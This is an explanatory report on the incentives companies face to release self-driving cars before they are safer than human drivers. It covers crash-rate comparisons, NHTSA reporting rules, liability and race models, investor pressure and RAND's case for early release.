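# Would firms release unsafe self-driving cars? Incentives, staged rollout and human supervision

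## Driverless cars, driver assistance and what "worse than a human driver" means

In a self-driving car, sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Companies have carried passengers in them since the mid-2010s, at first with an employee at the wheel. By late 2026, people in more than a dozen American cities and several Chinese ones could hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

The company that builds a self-driving car largely decides when the software is good enough for the public, and it could decide too early. Would competition for customers, fear for its reputation and the prospect of paying damages stop a company from releasing a car that drives worse than people do? Where those pressures fail, how much does it help that companies usually release the cars a few at a time, with people supervising, so that problems can appear while the fleet is still small?

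Neither question has one answer for all "self-driving cars". The term covers both systems that need a human driver's full attention and systems that need no driver, and "worse than people" can mean at least six different things.

### Who watches the road

Companies and regulators classify these systems by levels set by SAE, the automotive engineers' society. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, restates the levels. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both in some circumstances, but the human driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. Both levels count as driver assistance, even if the driver seems to be doing little. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but the person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does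 all the driving in certain circumstances and needs nobody ready to take over, so the people inside are passengers. A Level 5 system would do all the driving everywhere, which none of the services described below offers.

NHTSA calls everything from Level 3 up an automated driving system. Below, the term mostly means Level 4, where no person is responsible for watching the road.

The "certain circumstances" are the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which a company lets its system drive. Engineers call them the operational design domain; this report calls them operating conditions. In San Antonio, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns, serves the airport, downtown and the north and north-east of the city inside a ring road, and stays off highways. A safety record earned there covers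 city streets in mild weather, and would be little evidence of how safely the same software drives on a motorway in snow.

A robotaxi is a car with an automated driving system that carries paying passengers. Before a company runs one without staff on board, it usually puts in a safety driver, a trained employee who is meant to take over before the system causes harm. Some companies instead put a "safety monitor" in the passenger seat, with fewer controls in reach. A remote operator works outside the car and advises the system when it gets stuck or, at some companies, drives the car from a distance.

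| Arrangement | Who drives | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | Human driver, with the system steering and braking | The human driver, all the time |
| Level 3 | The system, in some circumstances | The system, with a driver ready to take over on request |
| Automated driving on test | The system | The system, with a safety driver watching as a job |
| Driverless robotaxi (Level 4) | The system, within its operating conditions | The system; a remote operator may help |

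The levels in the table describe what a system is meant to become, so NHTSA treats a Level 4 prototype as an automated driving system even when an employee is at the wheel. The prototype may look the same as a Level 2 car from the pavement, since both have a person watching the road, but the person watching a Level 2 system is a customer with no training and plenty of other things to think about.

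Driver assistance and automated driving get confused even in official crash data. NHTSA warns that companies have reported driver-assistance crashes as automated-driving crashes, and vice versa. The two are especially easy to confuse with Tesla, which sells driver assistance to car owners and also runs its own robotaxis. A crash rate for "Tesla's self-driving" that combined them wouldn't show how safe either one is.

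### Several ways to be worse than a person

Waymo publishes a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance on comparable roads. Across five metropolitan areas, the benchmark is 3.77 crashes with any injury per million miles, and 0.21 with a serious injury or a death. For injury crashes with pedestrians, it is 0.34 per million miles, or about 93 crashes over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

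Now take an invented car and let it drive 100 million miles on those roads.

| Over 100 million miles | Average human drivers | The invented car |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 377 | 250 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 21 | 30 |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 34 | 50 |

The car has a third fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, and its maker could truthfully advertise that. But it also has over 40% more crashes that maim or kill, and it hits pedestrians far more often. A car could have this record if it were excellent at avoiding low-speed bumps in traffic, which are common, but poor at spotting people crossing unlit roads, which is a rarer but much more dangerous situation. Whether the company has released a car that is "worse than people" depends on which crashes are compared. Pedestrians who never ride in the car bear the extra risk without getting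 any of the benefit.

The result also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. The average includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers. Suppose sober, attentive drivers would have had only 220 injury crashes over the same distance. The invented car, with 250, would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. The average is the right comparison for a city concerned with its total injuries, as long as robotaxi trips replace a representative sample of ordinary driving. For a sober, attentive person choosing between driving her own car and taking a robotaxi, the right comparison is with drivers like herself rather than with the average.

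The 220 is an invented number, because nobody has the real figure. When testing collision avoidance before release, Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. Turning that model into a crash rate would require knowing how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive, and no public record gives that mileage. Nearly all published comparisons therefore use the average driver, who is easier to outperform.

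Whether a car is worse than a human driver also depends on the period measured. Suppose a car is released with a rate of 4.5 injury crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 3.77, and its maker lowers the rate to 2.0 after the first 10 million miles. The car has 45 injury crashes in those early miles, where people would have had about 38. If the improved car then drives another 200 million miles, it has 400, where people would have had 754. The car is worse than a human driver at release but far better over its life. However, the seven or so extra crashes come first, and the later reduction justifies early release only if the software improves as planned and the improvement required those public miles. A company that wants to launch has a strong incentive to believe that both conditions hold.

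Crash rates leave out some of the harm driverless cars can do. A car that blocks an ambulance, for example, can cause a death without hitting anyone. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services. The agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

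### What goes into a fair comparison

Crashes per million miles is the number of crashes involving the fleet's cars divided by the miles the fleet drove, in millions. Raw counts mislead because a growing fleet can have more crashes even as its driving improves. The usual rate also ignores fault, so it includes crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a light. The comparison with human drivers is fair as long as the human rate ignores fault too.

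Few choices affect a comparison with human drivers more than which roads the human crash rate comes from. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have less than half the human rate in San Francisco but about one and a half times the human rate in Phoenix. Compared with a national average, it could look better or worse than a human driver. To match the roads, Waymo uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most.

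The match is still imperfect. Crash rates rise late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages, so the benchmark can't be adjusted for time of day. The comparison therefore makes robotaxis look worse than it should if they do more than their share of late-night trips, and better if they do less. The benchmark also includes little or no driving in snow. That mattered little while Waymo operated only in warm cities, but Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that the company opened its service to the public in Denver in September.

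The human and driverless figures must also count the same kinds of crash. Human figures come mostly from police reports, which miss some crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo uses this estimate to correct the human figure, raising it by nearly half. A good part of the 3.77 therefore depends on an estimate that may not hold equally in every city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons depend less on estimates.

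A subtler mistake, which can reverse a result, is to compare one group's crashed vehicles per mile with another's crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one in 100. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and both figures describe the same events. A robotaxi fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be about a quarter better than human drivers, but it would look about a third worse if it were compared with 1.9.

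Waymo builds this benchmark itself and has an interest in the result, but the method has been peer reviewed, and the company publishes the mileage and crash lists that others need to repeat the calculations. The section on crash records gives the results for each company's cars. Even a good result wouldn't settle whether a car was fit for release, because the miles are driven after release. Waymo relies on a safety case to make the release decision. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use.

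### What companies must report

The crash counts in the fraction come largely from reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The version in force since June 2025 applies to the companies it names, of which there are 106 according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the data collection. The reporting duty covers crashes on public roads in which the company's system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore can't avoid the rule because its system handed control back just before the crash.

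A company has five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs a tow. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

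Companies must also report less serious crashes each month, but only those involving automated driving. These crashes must be reported if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car hit the other vehicle. Companies don't have to report near misses.

The different reporting thresholds make the totals misleading to compare. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crashes a year from automated driving and 3,704 reports from driver assistance, but the automated total includes minor damage that a driver-assistance maker doesn't have to report. More important, the order doesn't collect mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for companies whose mileage is available elsewhere. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning tool for finding defects and says it is not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparison between technologies. Companies may also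 ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the written account of the crash confidential, along with whether the car was within its operating conditions, which is often what one would want to know about a car released too early.

### Who runs driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo is in 15 markets and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. California accounts for much of that, with 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports a plan to expand the fleet fivefold in 14 months. Tesla started later and is growing faster. KEDT reports that it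 serves riders only in Texas and Florida, and that the number of its autonomous vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Zoox, which Amazon owns, won a federal exemption in July to deploy up to 2,500 of its purpose-built robotaxis a year for two years. It still needed permission from individual states, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

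Apollo Go, run by the internet company Baidu, has the largest published distance of any Chinese robotaxi service. Baidu (2026) reports that it was present in 30 cities and had covered more than 390 million autonomous kilometres (about 240 million miles) by the end of October. It is only testing so far in some of those cities, including London, and "autonomous" kilometres may include driving with a safety driver on board, so the total isn't comparable with Waymo's driverless miles. Apollo Go runs fully driverless cars in Shenzhen and, commercially, in Dubai. Its rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to the stock exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026).

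## When it pays a firm to release: timing, investment and competition

A company with a working but imperfect car can release it this year or keep improving it. Release brings revenue, driving data for improving the software, and a foothold in the market before rivals arrive. It also leads to crashes, but the company counts only the harm that affects its own finances, through damages, insurance premiums, lost customers or lost permits.

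Suppose an extra year of service is worth $5 million to a company before crash costs, and its cars do $8 million of harm in that year. A company that bears half the harm gains $1 million by releasing. A company that bears all of it would lose $3 million, so it waits. But waiting isn't always better for everyone else. If human drivers would have done $7 million of harm on the same trips, the release adds only $1 million of harm and creates $5 million of value. The company pays for its own cars' crashes but gets no credit for the human crashes they replace. Making companies bear crash costs can therefore fail to stop the release of a car that is worse than human drivers, or delay one that is better.

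### The worst car a company can sell

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022), in *Smart Products*, modelled this comparison mathematically and fitted the model to the American car market. The numbers below come from the article's 2020 preprint. In the model, one company can make a self-driving car, while competing makers sell conventional cars at cost. The company chooses how much to spend on safety, when to launch and what price to charge. It pays a fraction β of the damage from its cars' crashes, whether or not it was careless. In practice, β depends on the law and the courts.

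| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Crashes per self-driving car per year | Falls as the company invests |
| αₒ | Crashes per conventional car per year | 0.074 |
| D | Damage per crash | $39,200 |
| β | Share of D that the company pays | 0 to 1 |
| k(z) | The part of a damage bill z that the car's owner really bears | τz/(τ + z), with τ = $50,000 |
| vₒ | Yearly value of a conventional car to its owner | $8,200 |
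| v̄ | Yearly value of a self-driving car to the keenest buyer | $9,200 |

The function k is there because owners don't bear the full cost of their crashes. Insurance pays above the deductible, and people without much money can't pay large claims. For a crash of average size, k(D) is about $22,000 of the $39,200. (The preprint prints τ as 50.000 while giving the other sums in thousands of dollars. Only $50,000 reproduces the launch thresholds that Dawid and Muehlheusser report; $50 million does not.)

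A buyer compares what each car is worth to her per year, after the crash costs she expects to bear. A conventional car gives her vₒ − αₒ·k(D), less the yearly cost of the car. A self-driving car gives the keenest buyer v̄ − α·k((1 − β)D), less its own yearly cost. The company's price has to cover the cost of building the car, which is the same for both kinds in the model, plus the damages it expects to pay, αβD a year. The building costs cancel, so the company can make a sale without a loss only if

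v̄ − α·k((1 − β)D) − αβD ≥ vₒ − αₒ·k(D)

Solving for α gives the highest crash rate at which anyone will buy:

**α_max = (v̄ − vₒ + αₒ·k(D)) / (βD + k((1 − β)D))**

If the company pays no damages, β is 0 and the formula becomes αₒ + (v̄ − vₒ)/k(D). This is always above αₒ, the conventional car's crash rate, as long as somebody values the self-driving car more than a conventional one. With the calibrated numbers, it is 0.074 + 1,000/22,000, or about 0.12. The company can therefore sell self-driving cars that have about 12 crashes a year per 100 cars, compared with 7.4 for conventional cars. Buyers accept some extra risk in exchange for not having to drive, and they ignore the risk to other people.

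In the model, the company launches as soon as its crash rate falls to α_max, because from then on it can sell at a profit and no early crash reduces later sales. Buyers are also assumed to know the true crash rate, which is generous because the company itself may not know it at launch. If buyers believed the rate was half its true value, a company that paid no damages could sell a car with about 24 crashes per 100 cars a year.

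| Company's share of damage (β) | Crashes per 100 cars a year at launch | Compared with conventional cars | Does the company develop the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | about 60% more | Yes |
| 0.15 | 10.1 | 37% more | Yes |
| 0.29 | 9.0 | 21% more | Indifferent |
| 0.60 | 7.4 | equal | No |
| 1 | 6.7 | about 10% fewer | No |

The crash rates in the table follow from the formula, and the last column follows from the investment costs given below. Under this kind of liability, any β high enough to ensure human parity at launch also makes the company abandon the car. In every case where the company goes ahead, its first cars crash at least a fifth more often than conventional ones.

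### What full liability can and can't prevent

With β at 1, the company can sell only once its car has 6.7 crashes per 100 cars a year, slightly fewer than human drivers have. It would be easy to conclude that making companies pay for everything guarantees human parity. It doesn't, and the formula shows why. Setting β = 1 and asking when α_max exceeds αₒ gives

v̄ − vₒ > αₒ·(D − k(D)) = 0.074 × $17,200 ≈ $1,300 a year

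The right-hand side is the part of a conventional car's expected crash damage that its owner doesn't pay for. The car causes about $2,900 of expected damage a year, of which the owner bears about $1,600 and insurers, victims and everybody else bear the other $1,300. A self-driving car under full liability doesn't get this $1,300 subsidy, so it has to be safer than a conventional car to compete on equal terms. But once the keenest buyer would pay more than $1,300 a year extra for a self-driving car, the company can launch one that is less safe than a human driver, pay for all the damage and still make money.

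In the calibration her premium is $1,000, so full liability only narrowly secures parity. Dawid and Muehlheusser did not observe that premium but derived it from an assumption that 16% of buyers would prefer a self-driving car at equal price and safety. They took the 16% from research on early adopters of other products. The threshold of $1,300 a year is about $5 per working day, which a commuter who gets two hours back each day might easily pay.

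The threshold looks even easier to pass for robotaxis. Dawid and Muehlheusser model cars that people buy, and assume that both kinds cost the same to build. A robotaxi company also saves a driver's wages, and that saving plays the same role in the formula as the buyer's enthusiasm. If a robotaxi drives five times as far as a private car and has five times as many crashes, the threshold rises to about $6,400 a year. A full-time driver costs several times that, though the cost of sensors, depots and remote operators offsets some of the saving. So if driverless operation becomes much cheaper than employing drivers, ordinary compensation alone may not stop a company from running cars that are somewhat less safe than human drivers.

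There is a limit to how much worse than conventional cars a released car can be, because crash costs grow with every crash and α_max rises only in proportion to the premium. With full liability and a premium of $2,000 a year, private self-driving cars could have about 9.3 crashes per 100 cars a year, a quarter more than conventional cars. In the model, a firm has no reason to sell a car that crashes ten times as often as human drivers do.

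### Why more liability can make cars less safe at first

A company can change its crash rate only gradually. In the model, the company builds up a stock of safety work, S, which loses 7% of its value a year unless the company keeps investing. The crash rate is 0.12/(0.05 + S), so each further cut in crashes takes more work than the last. To get from the crash rate at which it would launch with zero liability to parity with human drivers, the company must raise S from 0.95 to 1.57.

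Dawid and Muehlheusser find that a higher β makes cars safer in the long run, because a company that sells many cars saves a lot of money by preventing crashes. In the early years, a higher β makes the technology less safe, because a company with no sales has no damages to avoid, and expecting to pay damages later reduces the profit it is investing to earn. For about the first eight years, the technology is safest if β is 0. A β of 0.29 produces the safest car only after 20 years. A higher β also delays launch, which comes after 7.3 years at a β of 0.29.

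Above 0.29 the company never develops the car. This number isn't an estimate of where real companies would give up, because Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on what it costs to make self-driving software safer. They chose cost figures that gave plausible launch dates and ensured that such a tipping point existed. If safety work were cheaper, the company would go ahead even at full liability. In 2026, companies are spending billions on robotaxis in a country where they can be sued, so liability evidently hasn't made them give up. But it has deterred new products in other industries. In a 1988 survey of firms by McGuire, which Dawid and Muehlheusser cite, about a third said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and an equal number said it had led them not to introduce new ones.

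Even a company that pays no damages invests in safety in this model, because buyers who expect to bear some crash costs will pay more for a safer car. But it invests less than would be best for society. Dawid, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment*, add another reason for underinvestment, which they call the rival externality. A better self-driving car brakes or swerves in time to avoid some crashes that human drivers would otherwise cause. The company can't charge those drivers for this benefit, which also makes the competing conventional car a slightly better product.

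### Standards that a car must meet

A court or regulator can set a safety standard instead of making the company pay a fixed share of all damage. Under a negligence rule, the company pays in full for crashes if its car falls short of the standard and pays nothing if the car meets it. Dawid and Muehlheusser find that this speeds up early safety work, because meeting the standard brings a large and immediate reward. A very lax standard changes nothing, while a moderate one makes the company hold the car back until it complies. If the standard is stricter than the safety level at which the company could sell under full liability, the company launches before meeting the standard and pays for crashes until it does.

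Human parity falls into the moderate range in their calibration, so a negligence rule set at parity would make the company wait until its car met that standard. But if the keenest buyers will pay more than the $1,300 threshold described earlier, the company does better by launching a substandard car and paying the damages. A legal minimum prevents this because no car may go on sale until it meets the standard. Otherwise the two rules work much alike in the model. Neither makes cars safer in the long run than they would be with no liability, because once a company has met the standard, the rule gives it no reason to improve further.

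Surprisingly, the standard with the greatest total benefit in the model is *below* human parity, at about 8.5 crashes per 100 cars a year, some 15% more than conventional cars have. When firms instead pay damages in proportion to their cars' crashes, the best β is 0. Both results come from adding up everyone's gains and losses in dollars. This weighs the convenience of people who ride in the cars against the injuries of people who may not, and an earlier launch also brings forward the years in which the cars are safer than human drivers. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't trade one person's commute against another person's broken leg will reject this way of counting. The result for the standard also depends on courts or regulators being able to tell whether a new car meets it, which takes a great deal of driving to establish.

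### Releasing now and fixing later

In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, a car's crash rate stays the same after it is sold. Real self-driving cars, however, receive software updates over the air. *Smart products and R&D*, by Huberts, Dawid and Kort, models a company that has the option to launch a product and then the option to update it. The length and outcome of the company's research are uncertain, and it also chooses its production capacity. The paper examines how the option to update affects investment and the crash rate, with and without safety regulation.

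A rough calculation with the earlier numbers shows how much could be at stake. Take the case of full liability, in which the company can sell a car with at most 0.067 crashes a year. Suppose that after two years it will send every car an update that halves the human crash rate, to 0.037. With future costs discounted at 3% a year, and a typical car lasting 15 years or so, the two years before the update make up only about 17% of the crash costs that matter to the company. The highest initial crash rate α₁ then satisfies

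0.17·α₁ + 0.83 × 0.037 = 0.067

which gives about 0.21, nearly three times the human rate. A company that paid for every crash could still break even on its keenest customer.

That is a limit rather than a forecast, because a company might earn more by waiting two years and selling the better car. Customers might not believe in the update, a regulator might take the cars off the road before it arrived, or the update might not work. But a company that sincerely believes a fix is coming will make the same launch decision whether or not the fix arrives, and software schedules tend to be optimistic.

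The logic is slightly different for a robotaxi, since a passenger pays for one ride and gains nothing from a software update two years later. The company does gain from the update because it keeps the fleet, so it may accept losses on early rides, including crash costs, to get the data for a better system.

Later sales can also discourage a firm from releasing unreliable software. In *How to Promote Autonomous Driving with Evolving Technology*, a pricing model from 2025, buyers first decide whether to buy the car, the self-driving hardware and the software, based on how reliable they expect it to be. Later they revise that expectation and decide again whether to buy or subscribe. A company that makes much of its money at the second stage has a reason not to disappoint buyers at the first, but buyers notice awkward driving much sooner than a small rise in the risk of a rare crash.

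*How to Promote Autonomous Driving with Evolving Technology* (2025) models a single manufacturer, though, so buyers can't buy from a competitor.

### What rivals change

Most economic models of self-driving cars have only one producer, so they leave out the competitive pressure that people usually have in mind when they worry about unsafe releases. *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* (Baumann and Heine, 2013) offers the closest formal treatment, a general model of several firms racing to finish a new product. Each firm chooses how fast to work. Faster work costs more and leaves more undetected faults, so the product is more likely to hurt people. The first firm to finish gets the whole market.

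When one firm speeds up, the others do too, and the more firms there are, the earlier and riskier the launch. Higher damages slow every firm down. Baumann and Heine conclude that if competition is fierce, compensating victims may not be enough, and courts may need to award punitive damages, which exceed the harm done (β > 1 in the notation above).

How much a rival pushes a company to launch early depends on what the company would lose by coming second. Suppose, for illustration, that the market is worth $10 billion to whoever launches first, and another year of testing would save $1 billion in crash costs. A company without rivals would lose only a year's interest by waiting, or $300 million at 3%, so it waits. If a rival has a 30% chance of launching during that year, and coming second is worth nothing, waiting costs a further $3 billion on average, so the company launches now. But if coming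 second still leaves the company with a business worth $9 billion, the rival adds only $300 million to the cost of waiting, so the company waits.

How much competition speeds up release depends on how much a firm loses by being second. By late 2026 the robotaxi market doesn't look winner-take-all. Waymo had a lead of several years, and Tesla and Zoox entered anyway. Baidu and Pony.ai compete in China. The first company in a city may still gain loyal customers, good depot sites and a head start on data, which would make second place worth less than first. I expect the Baumann and Heine result to hold in a weaker form, with competition bringing launches forward by less than in a patent race.

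Researchers on advanced AI have also developed race models. In one by Armstrong and colleagues, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Choosing less safety improves its chance of winning, and the others respond by cutting theirs. These models apply only partly to cars, because they usually involve a disaster that hits every competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share such a hazard and race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A robotaxi crash mostly hurts the company whose car it was. Rivals suffer only if the public blames the whole technology, and they may even gain that company's customers.

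Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they don't generally race to sell untested drugs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes this to regulation, liability and market forces, which make drug companies bear more of the cost of a safety failure. On that view, competition strengthens the incentives a company already has, and does the most damage where the company bears little of the harm.

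Direct evidence that competition has caused unsafe launches is thin. An opinion article in The Conversation blames competition for premature releases by Tesla, Uber and Boeing, but doesn't compare them with companies under less pressure. *The Role of Uncertainty for Product Announcement Strategies* (Dawid, Kohlweyer and colleagues, 2024) even suggests that caution can win customers. It simulates competing makers that promise either a launch date or a level of quality for their next model, using survey data on German consumers. The makers that promised quality had the advantage. Robotaxi companies tend to announce fleet sizes with dates attached, which is closer to promising a date, though they aim those promises at investors as much as at riders.

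### Investors and founders who plan to leave

In these models, the company cares about its profits forever, but the people running a real company may not. Koopman (2022), in *The effect of AV company business models on safety*, argues that a company that plans to run its cars for decades has good reason to make them reasonably safe, but that many developers have shorter time horizons. Koopman is a Carnegie Mellon professor and the main author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles.

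Venture capital can commit a start-up to delivering a product within five years, which has proved far too short. To raise more money, the company needs milestones that investors can see. Taking the safety driver out of the car is one, and it is much easier to show than better safety engineering. Founders who plan to sell the company or list it on the stock market face a similar temptation, since buyers have tended to pay for visible progress in what the car can do, and the new owners then have to deal with any remaining safety problems.

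On the earlier numbers, only about 17% of a car's expected crash costs fall in the first two years after its sale. A founder who leaves after two years therefore avoids about 83% of them, unless the new owner estimates those later costs and pays less for the company. An acquirer with its own engineers can base that estimate on the software and test records. Small shareholders can't inspect these, and a driverless launch may be the best evidence they have.

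Koopman gives reasons but no measurements, and he wrote when start-ups made up more of the industry. His argument applies less to Waymo and Zoox, because their owners, Alphabet and Amazon, don't need to sell them within five years and have other businesses to protect. It still applies to start-ups and to any manager whose pay or reputation depends on meeting this year's fleet target.

### The case for releasing early

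Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known argument that waiting to release self-driving cars is more dangerous than releasing them early. Their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting didn't save more lives under any of the conditions they tried, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

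RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than people | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% better | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

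Kalra and Groves reason that self-driving software improves with experience on the road, so it improves faster with a large fleet than with a small test fleet. In these two scenarios, however, early release brings near-perfect cars forward by only five years. Much of the difference in lives saved comes from people starting to adopt self-driving cars 20 years earlier.

The head start is an assumption. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, say that the model doesn't predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve; the user supplies those figures. They considered rapid improvement without widespread use implausible, but that judgment now looks weaker. According to IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Even the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had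 reached by June 2026 are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. A company can evidently gather a lot of experience without selling cars to millions of people. Crash records are needed to judge how much its safety has improved as a result.

The cars in RAND's study are also safer than the average driver from the first day, so the study doesn't support releasing cars that are less safe. Even a car 10% safer than average could be more dangerous than a sober driver, because the average is "somewhere between drunk and sober" (Goodall, 2021). A careful driver who switched to such a car would take on more risk so that overall risk could fall.

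Cyclists and pedestrians have no say in which cars are on the street, and in RAND's count a passenger saved cancels out a pedestrian killed. Their lack of consent matters much more if self-driving cars move risk from passengers to pedestrians, while a company earns the fares, than if the risk falls for everyone. In the second case, it is fair to reply that nobody consents to human drivers either, and that refusing a safer car also puts people at risk without their agreement. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) argue that public trust will require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as people expect conventional ones to be.

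Without that trust, early release could defeat its own purpose. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry, and concluded that the cars should be released when they are somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. According to Dawid and Muehlheusser, Dieter Zetsche, then head of Daimler, thought the public wouldn't tolerate even a tenth of today's road deaths if machines caused them. RAND's two scenarios can be used to estimate roughly how likely a backlash would have to be to make waiting the better choice. If a backlash meant that none of the 1.1 million lives were saved, and late release carried no such risk, early release would still save more lives on average as long as the chance of a backlash was below 47%. But few companies are choosing between releasing now and releasing in 20 years. If a shorter delay would reduce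 the number of lives saved by only 5%, a 5% chance of a permanent backlash would cancel the gain from releasing early.

RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company. It states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work, which was peer reviewed.

When a single company decides whether to launch a small fleet this year, very few lives are directly at stake. Americans die on the road a little over once per 100 million miles driven. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year and is 10% safer than people would save about one life every eight years, and one that is 10% more dangerous would cause about one extra death in the same period. At 10 billion miles a year, the same 10% difference would mean about 12 fewer or 12 more deaths a year.

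## Liability: how much of the harm comes back to the firm

The economic models of release depend heavily on β, the share of crash damage that the company pays. No American statute sets that share, which depends on who gets hurt, whom they can sue, what they can prove and who else a jury blames. In one case against Tesla, the company's share could have been anywhere from zero to nearly twice the harm.

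### From the crash to the payment

Suppose a driverless robotaxi hits a pedestrian, whose medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $1 million. In the United States, she can sue the company that runs the service, the developer of the driving software, the carmaker and any supplier whose part failed. If a person had been driving with driver assistance switched on, she would normally sue the driver first.

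Her lawyer will probably argue several theories at once. A paper from about 2014 by Brookings, a Washington research institute, explains the main ones. Negligence means the company took less than reasonable care. Product liability requires a defect, and what she must prove depends on the kind of defect. If the company accidentally installs prototype software in one car, that car has a manufacturing defect, and the company pays however careful it was. If every car in the fleet has the same blind spot, the defect is in the design. Courts then generally ask whether an alternative design would have reduced the risk without making the product much less useful or much more expensive. A company can also be liable for failing to warn people of a risk.

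A fleet that drives worse than people will usually have a design problem, because all its cars run the same software. American "strict" product liability therefore helps a pedestrian hit by one of the cars less than its name suggests, because she still has to show that the company should have designed the cars better. Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a simpler test that would hold the software to a human driver's duty of care, so she would only need to show that a careful driver wouldn't have hit her.

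If the pedestrian crossed against the light, most states reduce her award by her share of the blame, and many give her nothing if that share is more than half. The company's insurer then pays up to the policy limit, and the company pays the rest if it can.

Insurance can make a firm pay for danger before anyone gets hurt. An insurer that expects a fleet to cost it 10 cents a mile in claims will charge a little more than that, and if new software doubles the expected claims, the premium should roughly double too. But the premium covers only the claims the insurer expects to pay. According to an article in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, most states require far less motor insurance than one serious injury costs. Health and disability insurers pay much of the rest, and they don't adjust their premiums for how anybody drives. New driving software also has little claims history, so its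 first premium is partly a guess.

### How much care each rule buys

Suppose a robotaxi company can choose among four levels of safety work. The figures are invented.

| Safety work | Yearly cost | Crash harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Basic | $2 million | $14 million | $16 million |
| Thorough | $5 million | $9 million | $14 million |
| Maximal | $9 million | $7 million | $16 million |

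Thorough safety work gives the lowest total cost, but the company considers its own cost, which is what it spends on that work plus the damages it expects to pay.

| Rule | None | Basic | Thorough | Maximal | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all harm compensated | $20m | $16m | $14m | $16m | Thorough |
| Strict liability, half the harm compensated | $10m | $9m | $9.5m | $12.5m | Basic |
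| Negligence, courts require thorough work | $20m | $16m | $5m | $9m | Thorough |
| Negligence, courts require only basic work | $20m | $2m | $5m | $9m | Basic |
| Design defect, one victim in five can prove it | $4m | $4.8m | $5m | $9m | None |

Negligence works as well as full strict liability here if courts know what thorough safety work looks like. The Cato article expresses doubt that they do, and warns that courts may fall back on industry custom, which can require less than is worth doing. The last row assumes that courts have the right standard but that most victims can't prove the company failed to meet it. If fewer than one in four can prove it, the company does best by doing no safety work.

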